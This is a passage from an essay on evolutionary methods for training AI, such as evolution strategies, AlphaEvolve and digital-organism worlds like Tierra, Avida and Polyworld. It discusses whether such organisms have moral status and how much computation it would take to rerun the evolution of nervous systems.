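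Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is more demanding. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that evolution strategies need large populations for pretraining, and describes a way to run far larger ones efficiently. It also notes that developers typically use gradients for both pretraining and fine-tuning, and Qiu and colleagues call reinforcement learning the dominant method of fine-tuning. Evolution strategies are therefore a serious new option for language models, but developers usually build these models in other ways.

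Other projects use language models to evolve programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses them to propose changes to a piece of code, for example to find a faster way to multiply matrices. Automatic tests run and score each new version. The system keeps successful versions in a database and draws on them to generate further changes, while the others drop out of use.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies a similar process to coding agents. Each agent is a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions. It produces offspring by rewriting that code, but the language model itself does not evolve. The system tests the offspring on programming tasks and keeps an archive of variants, since a mediocre one may have better descendants. Jeff Clune, who worked on POET, helped create the system.

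### Which methods resemble an ecosystem?

Methods called evolutionary differ in how much they resemble an ecosystem. Evolution strategies trained the walkers in POET, which move through a landscape and stumble over its obstacles. Qiu and colleagues used the same kind of update to tune language models that answer questions. A noisy copy of a language model has no body, territory or predators. An AlphaEvolve candidate may be just a sorting or scheduling procedure.

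The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify because its agents act over many steps and change the files they work on. But the differences they inherit are in the code around a language model, which itself stays the same. If using that model creates some kind of experience, evolution did not introduce it, and ordinary use of the model would raise the same question.

NEAT's pole balancers, POET's walkers and XLand's players come closer, since each has something like a lifetime in an environment. But a POET walker meets no other creature. XLand's players meet rivals and can remove them from the world, but a removed player returns after three seconds. No agent starves or gives birth. Instead, a program outside the world compares scores and selects which networks to copy.

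Barricelli's self-copying patterns were closer to an ecosystem in this respect, because they competed for space inside their own world. Artificial life researchers have built many richer worlds since a workshop revived the field in 1987. Taylor and colleagues report that such systems often begin with a burst of interesting activity and then stop producing anything new of importance. Worlds that stall like this are of little use to engineers who want advanced AI. The usefulness of the organisms in these worlds, or of the agents in XLand, does not determine whether they matter morally.

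### Does gradient training remove the motive?

Part of the case for evolving minds is that, as Wang and colleagues point out, natural evolution is the only process that has ever produced human-level intelligence, and it did so without anyone choosing the problems to be solved. An engineer who didn't know how to design a mind might reasonably copy that process. Tomasik's vision of enormous numbers of self-aware learning agents would be more plausible if engineers had to work this way.

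The success of natural evolution shows that evolution can produce intelligence given enough time and organisms, but not that evolution is necessary or takes little computation. Gradient-trained language models now write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, and developers built them without evolving generations of digital animals.

Part of the reason is that gradient training learns more from a given amount of experience. A POET walker may act for 2,000 steps, but the evolution strategy uses only its total score. Gradient training on 2,000 words of text can check a language model's prediction at nearly every word and calculate how each weight contributed to each error. Evolution has to get the same information from differences between whole lives.

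The disadvantage may grow with the size of the network. Salimans and colleagues explain that an evolution strategy in effect tests the slope of the score in random directions, and that in general the number of steps needed can rise in proportion to the number of weights, though the real difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network. This may be why evolution strategies can fine-tune a huge language model. The model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, and the remaining improvement could be fairly simple.

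Human data also lets engineers skip most of the history that a simulation would have to repeat. Text contains grammar, arithmetic, descriptions of places, and arguments about what other people want. Biological evolution and human culture produced all of this through a long process in which animals and people suffered. A language model can learn from the results, while a population that began with random networks would have to evolve anything comparable itself.

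Together, these points greatly weaken the engineering motive for recapitulation (rerunning on computers about as much evolution as produced intelligence on Earth). They barely affect the scientific and strategic motives. A language model trained on human text cannot show how often intelligence arises on other planets, or what would have evolved there.

Gradient training may also involve many lives. An XLand agent was trained over 22 million episodes of gradient-based reinforcement learning, and a company could train far more capable agents in the same way. Anyone worried about mass-produced minds therefore has reason to watch reinforcement learning as closely as evolution. The difference is that gradient training can improve an agent throughout its existence, so it doesn't need to delete most of a population in every round.

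### What would make evolved agents more common?

A shortage of suitable human data would strengthen the case for evolution. Wang and colleagues argued in 2019 that as the tasks needed to improve AI become more complex, less data is available for them. A system that invents its own tasks would avoid this limit. It might need agents that act in simulated worlds, although gradient-based reinforcement learning, rather than evolution, could train those agents.

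Tasks with very late rewards would favour evolution more directly. If an agent acts for a month and only then learns whether it succeeded, it is hard to identify which actions led to the result, as gradient-based reinforcement learning needs to do. According to Salimans and colleagues, the random error in a simple version of this method's gradient estimate grows with the length of the episode, while the error in an evolution strategy's estimate does not. Evolution could therefore become attractive for training agents with long lifetimes, which would also be the most worrying agents if they could suffer. Gradient methods can reduce the problem, for example by learning to predict later rewards from the current situation.

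Cheaper hardware for running networks would also make evolution more practical. An evolution strategy can use chips designed only to run finished networks, because it does not need the memory-intensive calculations of gradient training. Its processors can share single scores instead of long lists of changes. For now, these savings would most likely lead to larger populations of noisy language models, since researchers have recently had success with them. Engineers would have a stronger reason to build rich worlds full of evolving agents if someone found a way to keep those worlds from stagnating.

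Even then, engineers would probably combine evolution with gradient learning, as XLand did. An agent that learns from every step needs fewer generations to reach the same ability than one whose weights are fixed from birth, so a purely Darwinian method would need some other advantage to justify the extra generations.

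## Do the digital organisms that exist today have moral status?

Today's digital organisms are probably too simple to have moral status, and any that do have it would matter very little individually. Accounts of artificial life experiments can suggest otherwise because researchers write about hunger, parasites and death. In each system, these words refer to particular operations in a program, some of which are much closer to their biological namesakes than others.

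### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra around 1990. Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* explains that a run begins with one ancestor of 80 instructions in a memory that can hold about 60,000. There are 32 kinds of instruction, so each one can be encoded in five bits and the ancestor's genome is 400 bits long.

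The ancestor searches memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, then subtracts one address from the other to find its length. It reserves a memory block of that length and copies itself into it one instruction at a time. A final instruction gives the copy its own virtual processor. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. Random errors introduce variation among the organisms.

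Tierra's operating system gives every organism a regular turn on the processor, so although Ray compares processor time to energy, no organism runs out of it, and nothing in the code corresponds to hunger. An organism can, however, lose its place in memory. When memory is about 80 percent full, with roughly 375 organisms, a routine Ray named the reaper starts deleting those at the top of a queue. Newborns enter at the bottom. An organism usually moves up one place when it makes an error, and down one place when it succeeds at one of two difficult instructions. Badly flawed programs therefore die early, though the risk of death also rises with age.

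Ray (1995), in *Mortality*, explains that the reaper "kills" an organism by cancelling its memory allocation and removing it from the reaper's queue and the queue for the processor. The dead organism's code stays in memory. The operating system keeps the reaper's queue, and the organism's own processor has an error flag but no record of how close the organism is to being killed.

Parasites appeared without any help from Ray. In one case, a single changed bit made an organism mistake a pattern in its middle for the pattern at its end. It measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring without the copying code. These offspring could not reproduce alone, so they used a neighbour's copying code. Tierra allows this because organisms can read and run each other's code, though they cannot overwrite it. The neighbour lost none of its code, and its main disadvantage was having another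 competitor for space.

An arms race followed over about a billion steps. Organisms of 79 instructions evolved some resistance to the parasites, and parasites of 51 instructions evaded this resistance. "Hyper-parasites" then evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the code replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite made copies of the hyper-parasite. This is the nearest thing to predation in Tierra, and it consists of changing a few numbers in another program's registers.

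### Avida

Avida developed from Tierra and adds rewards for computation. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution builds complicated abilities out of simple ones. The ancestral organism had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Each organism received energy in proportion to the length of its genome, and executing each instruction used one unit.

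An organism could get more energy by performing any of nine logic operations on strings of 32 bits. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32, and each easier operation multiplied it by 2 to 16. Because the rewards multiply together, an organism that performed all nine would receive energy about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

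EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one closely studied population, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so. The reward for performing EQU is only extra processor time. The organism learns nothing from it during its life, and no part of its program evaluates it as good. An organism that earns no rewards runs more slowly than its neighbours, but it would execute the same instructions in the same order at any speed, so nothing in its processing resembles hunger.

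An organism in Avida usually dies when another organism reproduces. In the standard arrangement, each organism occupies a cell on a grid, and a newborn overwrites the organism in the cell it takes. Organisms can also die when they reach an age limit. The standard version has no predators, but CSIC, Spain's national research council, maintains a version that also allows parasites and hosts to evolve together.

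### Polyworld

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, described in 1994, looks much more like an animal's world. Its organisms are coloured shapes that move around a flat surface with food on it. The program draws the scene from each organism's position and feeds the resulting row of pixels into that organism's small neural network, whose outputs control moving, turning, eating, mating and fighting. Genes determine bodily features, such as size and strength, and the general layout of the network. The network also changes during the organism's life, following a simple rule based on which units are active together.

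In Polyworld, an organism is hungry when its energy level, a number the program tracks, is low. Every action uses energy, as does the activity of the organism's neural network, and eating restores it. The energy level is one of the network's inputs, so a hungry organism can behave differently from a well-fed one. Fighting lowers the energy of another organism that is touching the attacker. When an organism's energy for staying alive reaches zero, the program removes it and leaves food in its place, so a predator can fight another organism to death and eat what remains. In one of Yaeger's runs, the population consisted of what he called "indolent cannibals", which stayed close together and mated with, killed and ate one another.

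Polyworld can start with an ordinary fitness function to keep the population going. Once the organisms can maintain their own numbers, the program stops scoring them, and selection depends on which ones find food, survive and mate. This makes Polyworld the most similar of the three systems to a natural ecosystem, even though its organisms contain no code for copying themselves and the program has to create their young.

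### Newer systems

Recent projects have made such worlds much larger. In 2025, Joseph Bejjani and colleagues described simulated ecosystems with more than 60,000 agents at once, each with its own neural network. The agents had no reward to maximize and evolved only through reproduction, mutation and selection. Some populations evolved to find food by sight, and some evolved predation. Certain behaviours appeared only in large enough worlds. The moral questions about each agent are much the same as in Polyworld, but there are far more agents.

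Digital Red Queen, a 2026 project from Sakana AI and MIT, uses a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a block of memory and compete to crash one another. Each new champion has to beat the earlier ones. In his Tierra paper, Ray doubted that Core War programs would ever be fully alive, because they could copy themselves but probably could not evolve. They can now evolve with a language model's help, but the sophistication is in the model, and the programs themselves are still short lists of instructions.

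### Three approaches and six criteria

*The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024), by an artificial life researcher and a philosopher, is the fullest discussion of these questions from within the field. It begins with three general approaches to ethics.

A utilitarian approach weighs beings by their capacity for pleasure and suffering. In a simple version, if a dog can feel half as much as a human, its interests get half the weight, and if an oyster feels nothing, it gets none. A deontological approach holds that some beings have claims on us that good overall consequences cannot override, such as a claim not to be tortured. A eudaimonistic approach, which goes back to Aristotle, focuses on flourishing, and sometimes also on what a kind or fair person would do.

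These approaches can give different answers for the same program. A Tierra organism that feels nothing doesn't matter morally to a utilitarian. But it can still succeed or fail at copying itself, and success is a very thin kind of flourishing. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel point out that theories of individual rights will have trouble with beings that merge, divide or have vague boundaries. Tierra already contains such cases. A parasite reproduces by running a neighbour's code, and one type of organism that evolved there can copy itself only when a similar organism is next to it in memory.

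Witkowski and Schwitzgebel then consider which features might give a being moral status. They doubt that embodiment determines it, because the mental and social capacities that seem important could probably exist in many physical forms. Consciousness is a more serious candidate, but on some theories almost everything is conscious, while on others only the most sophisticated organisms are. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note that people who accept the broadest theories may have to deny that consciousness alone gives a being high moral status, because otherwise very simple systems would have it too.

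Sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, is a narrower requirement than consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of a conscious being without pleasure or pain, like Spock from *Star Trek*, whom many people would still think it wrong to kill. Cognition and behaviour are easier to observe, but it is hard to say which abilities count. Being able to add numbers gives a computer no moral status, and human infants have full status even though they lack the abilities of adults. Under social attribution, a view associated with David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, a being gains moral status from its place in a community. Some thinkers also value life itself, with or without a mind.

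Witkowski and Schwitzgebel do not assess Tierra, Avida or Polyworld. Applied to them, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Tierra | Avida | Polyworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | A block of memory with no body | A program in a cell on a grid | A simulated body that moves and sees |
| Consciousness | None, except on the most generous theories | None, except on the most generous theories | Very unlikely, though a few more theories might allow it |
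| Sentience | No sign of pleasure or pain | No sign; rewards only add processor time | No clear sign, though energy level affects behaviour |
| Cognition and behaviour | Measures and copies itself | Copies itself and performs logic operations | Responds to sights and changes during life |
| Social attribution | Almost none | Almost none | Slight, since people can watch it act like an animal |
| Life | Yes, if copying and evolving are enough | Yes, if copying and evolving are enough | Doubtful, since the surrounding program makes the copies |

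Of the three systems, Polyworld does best on most of the mental criteria and worst on life, so the answer depends on which criteria matter. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 works on the subject and found that scholars seem to appeal most often to sentience or consciousness. All three systems almost certainly fail these criteria, though Polyworld comes closest to meeting them.

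### Does being alive matter?

Ray would count his organisms as alive because he considers a system living if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. In *What Tierra Is*, he insists that Tierra is natural evolution in a digital medium, not a model of life on Earth. NASA's stricter definition requires a chemical system, which excludes every program. Ray's organisms may not meet even his own definition, because digital evolution tends to stall after a promising start, as Taylor and colleagues observe.

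Even if Tierra is alive, that may carry little moral weight, since people kill bacteria with antibiotics without feeling guilty. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel reply that people would not treat microbes from another planet so casually. This could be because of their use to science, but Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think it reasonable to hold that the microbes would also be valuable in themselves because they would be unique and remarkable. Some artificial life, they suggest, might deserve protection for the same reason.

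This argument seems right about alien microbes, but it has little force for today's programs. It supports preserving a kind of life, not each member of it. A biologist could destroy a million alien cells in experiments without losing anything unique if the species survived. A Tierra population is also easy to preserve, because a researcher who saves the program and its starting conditions, including the random-number seed, can run the same history again. The value of life in this sense is also unrelated to suffering, and a world full of living things that felt nothing would not raise the concern about simulated evolution.

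### The case for a very small weight

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that existing reinforcement learning agents deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral consideration because they may be very slightly sentient. In his view, sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many of the relevant mental operations a mind performs and how complex they are. He adds that simple reinforcement learning reproduces, in simplified form, some of the brain operations that affect how well an animal's life goes.

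Much depends on whether sentience comes in degrees, as Tomasik claims. He thinks calling something conscious is like calling it a table. People group certain physical processes under a word, and no further fact settles the borderline cases. He also argues from evolution that if sentience had switched on all at once, two completely unconscious parents must at some point have had a child who grew up to be fully conscious, with a brain almost the same as theirs.

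Tomasik illustrates the view with a robot that has sensors for light, temperature and energy. The robot compares each reading with its usual level and broadcasts the most unusual one to the rest of its program. The program uses that reading to choose actions and keeps a record that the robot can report. This design is a crude implementation of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Tomasik thinks the robot is marginally sentient, though far less sentient than a human. Most people would deny that it feels anything.

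Tomasik's argument does not apply directly to Tierra, Avida or Polyworld because their organisms do not learn from rewards. Avida's rewards change which programs become common, so at most the population learns. But he also suggests extending concern to anything that pursues goals, even if it cannot learn. He gives the example of an elderly woman whom people would obviously still care about if her brain could no longer learn from reward but she otherwise lived as before.

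The comparison gives little support for the moral status of Tierra's organisms. As Tomasik recognizes, the woman would presumably still have the parts of her brain that make an experience feel good or bad, and a Tierra organism has never had anything similar. He also accepts that his extension might cover route planners, database software and even a protein that folds into its lowest-energy shape. He thinks their moral weight could be so small that including them would make little practical difference.

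### The case for no weight at all

The argument from evolution shows, at most, that sentience increases gradually, and that increase could have begun after a long period at zero. Early nervous systems may have become more complex for millions of years without any feeling, and the first feelings may then have been very faint. In that case, there would be no sudden change between parent and child, and simple programs would still have a moral weight of exactly zero.

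The robot example can also be used against Tomasik's conclusion. He admits that it is easy to build a trivial program that meets a simple test for consciousness. One of his examples stores the word "happy" or "sad" under the label "mood", then smiles or cries depending on which word it finds there. Tomasik would not call this program appreciably conscious. A critic can say the same of the robot and conclude that a brief outline of global workspace theory leaves out whatever makes the brain's version conscious.

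Other objections are about what consciousness is. The philosopher Steve Torrance, whom Tomasik quotes, replies that his own consciousness is an objective fact and does not depend on whether anybody classifies him as conscious. If so, whether Tierra's organisms are conscious is also an objective fact, and they may feel nothing. Some theories hold that consciousness depends on the electrical and chemical properties of living brains, which would mean that no program is conscious. Tomasik rejects these theories because pointing to a brain's chemistry does not explain why the brain produces experience. This is a fair objection, but nobody has yet explained why computation would produce experience either.

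Tomasik also argues that people who think consciousness is either present or absent should still admit some chance that simple programs are conscious, and that even a small chance gives the programs a small expected moral weight. This is hard to object to in principle, since nobody can be certain about consciousness. But the chance may be extremely low for a program that does little more than copy 80 instructions.

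The best estimate seems to be that the organisms in Tierra and Avida have no moral status, because they contain nothing that represents a situation as good or bad for them. Polyworld is less clear because a low energy level feeds into an organism's neural network and can change its behavior, but this is far from evidence of feeling.

### Can huge numbers make up for tiny weights?

One of Ray's runs lasted 15 billion steps. If every birth took 813 steps, as it did for the ancestor, about 18 million births could have occurred. Suppose, generously, that each of these lives mattered a billionth as much as one day in the life of a fruit fly. Together they would matter as much as 26 minutes of one fly's life. With a weight of one millionth, they would matter as much as 18 days. Both totals are small, but the second is a thousand times the first, and we could not determine by experiment which weight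 is closer to the truth.

Tomasik makes a similar comparison between a fruit fly and a simple learning program. The fly has about 100,000 neurons, and he guesses that it matters thousands of times more than the program per update. But a computer can make thousands of updates in the time the fly makes one, so he concludes that a student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. He says he made the number up. The world contains roughly ten billion billion insects, so matching them would take more than a billion such laptops for every person on Earth.

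Larger computers will allow far more organisms, but they could also run fewer and more complex ones. Suppose that a computer can run either one large mind with a weight of 1 or a billion simple organisms, each using a billionth of the computing power. The total weight of the organisms depends on how quickly moral weight falls as a mind gets smaller:

| How an organism's weight depends on its share of the computing power | Weight of each organism | Total for a billion |
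|---|---|---|
| Square root of its share | about 0.00003 | about 32,000 |
| Equal to its share | 0.000000001 | 1 |
| Square of its share | 10^-18 | 0.000000001 |
| Zero below some minimum size | 0 | 0 |

Large numbers therefore make up for tiny weights only if weight falls no faster than computing power does. A billion simple organisms matter far more than one large mind in the first row, but hardly or not at all in the last two. If feeling needs a certain amount of machinery, such as memory, attention and some way of evaluating events, the later rows are more plausible for very simple programs. A civilization could then reduce the moral harm of its simulations by making the organisms simpler, even if it ran more of them.

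It also matters whether the weight represents a degree of feeling or a probability of it. Suppose a simulation contains a billion organisms, and each gets a weight of one millionth of a fly. Either way, the expected total is a thousand flies. If the weight is a degree, the simulation certainly does that much harm or good. If it is a probability, there is a one in a million chance that the organisms matter as much as a billion flies, and otherwise none of them matters. Adding more organisms would not make the outcome any more certain, because they are all built alike, so either all of them feel or none do.

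Some philosophers reject adding up small harms to different individuals. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his. On this view, small harms to a vast number of barely sentient programs could never outweigh one animal's agony. A utilitarian would reply that small harms are still harms, so enough of them must outweigh a large one. The disagreement matters only when the small harms compete with a larger one. If a simulation serves no serious purpose, even tiny harms would be a reason not to run it.

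Even if each digital organism has a tiny moral weight, multiplying that weight by a large number of organisms shows only how much they matter in total, not whether their lives are good or bad. Tomasik himself cannot tell whether a simple agent that balances a pole is suffering or enjoying itself, and it is even less clear what would count as either in organisms like Tierra's.

### Deletion and bad lives

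Tierra's reaper deletes organisms instantly, and they cannot anticipate it. If an organism could feel, a painless deletion would harm it mainly by depriving it of good future experiences. Deletion might benefit an organism whose future experiences would have been bad.

The moral approaches disagree about how serious this is. Ray's reaper deletes organisms to make room for others, so a utilitarian might see no overall loss if the newcomers lived equally well. A defender of rights would object that one being's happiness does not compensate another for being killed. Someone concerned with flourishing would care how much of its natural life the organism had completed.

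Death is also less final for a program. Gershenson (2018), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, describes death as the loss of an organism's organization, and wonders whether an organism has died if someone can create the same organization again. Tierra automatically saves the genomes of the types that reproduce successfully, so Ray could restart most of them after their deletion. Restoring an organism in Polyworld would require saving its whole state, because its network changes during its life. Gershenson notes that a computer can also store what an organism has acquired through development. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel consider whether being easy to copy makes an individual program less valuable. They find the idea troubling because people might apply the same reasoning to human workers who are easy to replace.

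As with XLand's agents, the number of deletions is a poor guide to what the organisms experience. Suppose there are two versions of Polyworld whose organisms can feel. In the first, 1,000 organisms each live for 100 time steps with plenty of food, and the program then deletes them instantly. In the second, 100 organisms each live for 1,000 time steps and are always close to starvation. Both worlds contain 100,000 time steps of life, and the first has ten times as many deaths, but only the organisms in the second go hungry. Saving every organism before its death would allow someone to restore it later but would not reduce the hunger.

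## How many lives and how much computation would it take to rerun evolution?

Ray's 15-billion-step run of Tierra could have included about 18 million births. The animals that have lived on Earth probably number more than 10^30, and simulating all their nervous systems would take between 10^41 and 10^51 arithmetic operations (FLOP). That is far beyond any existing computer, but one that ran on the Sun's entire power output might take from a fraction of a second to about a century. Most of this range comes from disagreement over how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron for one second.

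### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked whether engineers could create human-level AI by repeating what evolution did. They started with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, and so skipped most of the history of life. They left out Earth's bacteria and similar single cells, which number about 5 × 10^30, because computers run on electricity and an engineer wouldn't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

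They also counted neurons instead of animals. An evolutionary algorithm has to test every candidate, and testing usually takes the most computation. Testing intelligence plausibly means simulating a brain while it develops, learns and thinks, so the computation needed depends on the number of neurons.

About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, a deliberately generous estimate that gives a total of 10^24. They multiplied this by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods, which gave 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

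Finally, they supposed that the computer gets through a billion years of evolution in one year, a billion times faster than real time. The speed it needs is therefore:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOPS per neuron = 10^34 × FLOPS per neuron

The cost of a neuron depends on how much of it the program represents. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates how electric currents flow through the cell's membrane. More detailed models divide the neuron into many compartments and do a similar calculation for each, while the cheapest ones treat groups of neurons as a unit. Shulman and Bostrom's figures for these models give the following results, with the last column multiplying by the 32 million seconds in a year:

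| Model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom's published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure matches the table, but the lower one is a thousand times too small and would allow each neuron one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they took off three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for the models that need the least computation without first multiplying by the 1,000 FLOPS of a simple neuron. A typing error seems unlikely, since the paper gives the range twice and Bostrom repeated it in *Superintelligence*. The inputs don't seem to be misprinted either,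 because *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces the passage about insects and neurons with the same numbers.

The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not be enough to rerun evolution. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which reaches 10^31 FLOPS. That would just about be enough for the least demanding simulation on the printed figures, but with the corrected figure, the simulation would need another 20 years of progress. Shulman and Bostrom also thought that selecting directly for intelligence could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, perhaps 5, 10 or 25, but they had no way to estimate how many.

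### Why do two estimates differ by a factor of ten million?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines contains the best-known estimate of the computation done by evolution. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra used six "biological anchors", which are different guesses at how much computation went into "training" the human brain. Her evolution anchor is the computation that all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. She gave it a 10 percent weight, treating it as close to an upper limit.

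Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this estimate is a nematode, a tiny worm. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive now, and Cotra assumed 10,000 FLOPS for each. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOPS each would add a similar amount, but there were far fewer humans for almost all of history. She therefore assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode.

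*Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) estimates that simulating the last 500 million years to study evolution itself would take about 10^48 FLOP. The estimate assumes 10^25 neurons simulated for 1.6 × 10^16 seconds, or about 10^41 neuron-seconds, at 10 million FLOPS per neuron.

Cotra's calculation doesn't include a cost per neuron, but it implies one. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons, so 10,000 FLOPS per worm is about 33 per neuron. The two estimates then compare as follows:

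| | Cotra | Drescher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 3 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 33 |
| Seconds of history | 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.6 |
| FLOPS per neuron | 33 | 10^7 | 300,000 |
| Total FLOP | 10^41 | 1.6 × 10^48 | 16 million |

The difference in computation per neuron accounts for about 5.5 of the 7.2 orders of magnitude between the two estimates. If the world has 10^25 neurons, Cotra's total works out to only one operation per second for each neuron, and the difference in computation per neuron explains nearly the whole gap. Her figure would then also be close to the row of Shulman and Bostrom's table that requires the least computation, once that row is corrected.

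Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) explains that Cotra assumed the human brain has about 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), that each passes a signal about once a second, and that each signal counts as one operation. This estimates the useful work a brain does, whereas Drescher's figure is the computation needed to imitate the electrical behaviour of the cells that do that work. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's draft review of objections to Cotra's figure, points out that critics often confuse what evolution needed to produce intelligence with what people would need to simulate it.

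An engineer who only wants a clever agent might get by with something like Cotra's neurons. A biologist studying how nervous systems evolve may need to model the cells themselves, so Drescher's figure is probably the better guide when the motive is scientific. Whether either kind of neuron could support feeling is a separate question.

### How firm are the neuron costs?

These estimates are very uncertain, even for a single model. Drescher's figure for the Hodgkin-Huxley model is about eight times the 1.2 million FLOPS that Shulman and Bostrom give. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) gives a much higher estimate. It first puts a fruit fly's brain at 10^9 FLOPS, based on 100,000 neurons with 1,000 synapses each and ten signals a second. For a detailed simulation, it multiplies this by 1.2 million to get 1.2 × 10^15. But 1.2 million FLOPS is the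 computation needed to simulate a whole neuron, not each signal it receives. Multiplying it by 100,000 neurons gives 1.2 × 10^11 FLOPS, which is 10,000 times less.

Estimates for the human brain vary just as much. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses 10^15 FLOPS. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, reports a median of 10^18 from published estimates and says he once used 10^22 to 10^25 to be on the safe side. He warns that assuming a speed for the brain and then calculating its energy use can give "any answer you want". The same applies to assuming an amount of computation per neuron and scaling it up to the history of life.

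Ege Erdil estimated the computation from energy instead of neurons. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year, and the Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Together these cap the computation that could have happened on Earth. After rough deductions for inefficiency and for energy unrelated to evolution, Erdil arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

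Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body, reasoning that most of nature is less efficient than either. This lowered the ceiling to 6 × 10^40 or 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a brain's efficiency in FLOP per joule depends on how many FLOPS it performs, which is disputed. These ceilings also don't rule out Drescher's 10^48, because, as Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself did.

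### Could anyone afford it?

The largest AI training runs of 2025 used several times 10^26 FLOP, according to public estimates, and newer ones may well be bigger. Even a run of 10^28 FLOP would be 13 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's figure and 20 less than Drescher's.

Drescher has in mind a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of orbiting solar collectors. She assumes computers that use a million times the Landauer limit for each operation, which is better than most of today's, and gets 10^42 FLOPS from the whole Sun. At that speed:

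| Simulation | Total FLOP | Time at 10^42 FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | a tenth of a second |
| Drescher's 500 million years | 1.6 × 10^48 | about three weeks |
| Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neurons | 4 × 10^51 | about 120 years |

The speed looks optimistic. At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If each operation uses a million times that much energy, the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts can power about 10^41 operations a second. In the swarm design that Drescher describes, only about a third of the energy ends up as useful power. With both corrections, her simulation takes a little over a year instead of weeks, unless the computers run much colder. The delay would do little to discourage a civilization that could build such a swarm.

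A much earlier rerun seems less plausible. At the same efficiency, finishing even Cotra's 10^41 FLOP in a year would take about 50 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and finishing it in a century would still take about half of that sunlight. Faithful reruns are therefore a concern about civilizations that have expanded into space or found much more efficient computers. A society limited to one planet would have to take shortcuts, such as simulating fewer animals or a shorter history.

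A civilization with a star's worth of power could rerun evolution many times, and Drescher expects a superintelligence to want to because evolution may not repeat itself. By her figures, a million runs would take the star's entire output for about 50,000 years. An operator with other uses for the power might settle for a thousand runs, which would take 50 years.

### How many animals would live and die?

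Drescher describes each run as containing about 10^22 potentially sentient organisms, mostly nematodes and arthropods, the group that includes insects and crustaceans. This is the number alive at one time, and most of them live briefly, so the number that live during a whole run is far greater. Multiplying 10^22 organisms by the run's 1.6 × 10^16 seconds gives roughly 10^38 organism-seconds, where one organism-second is one second of one organism's life.

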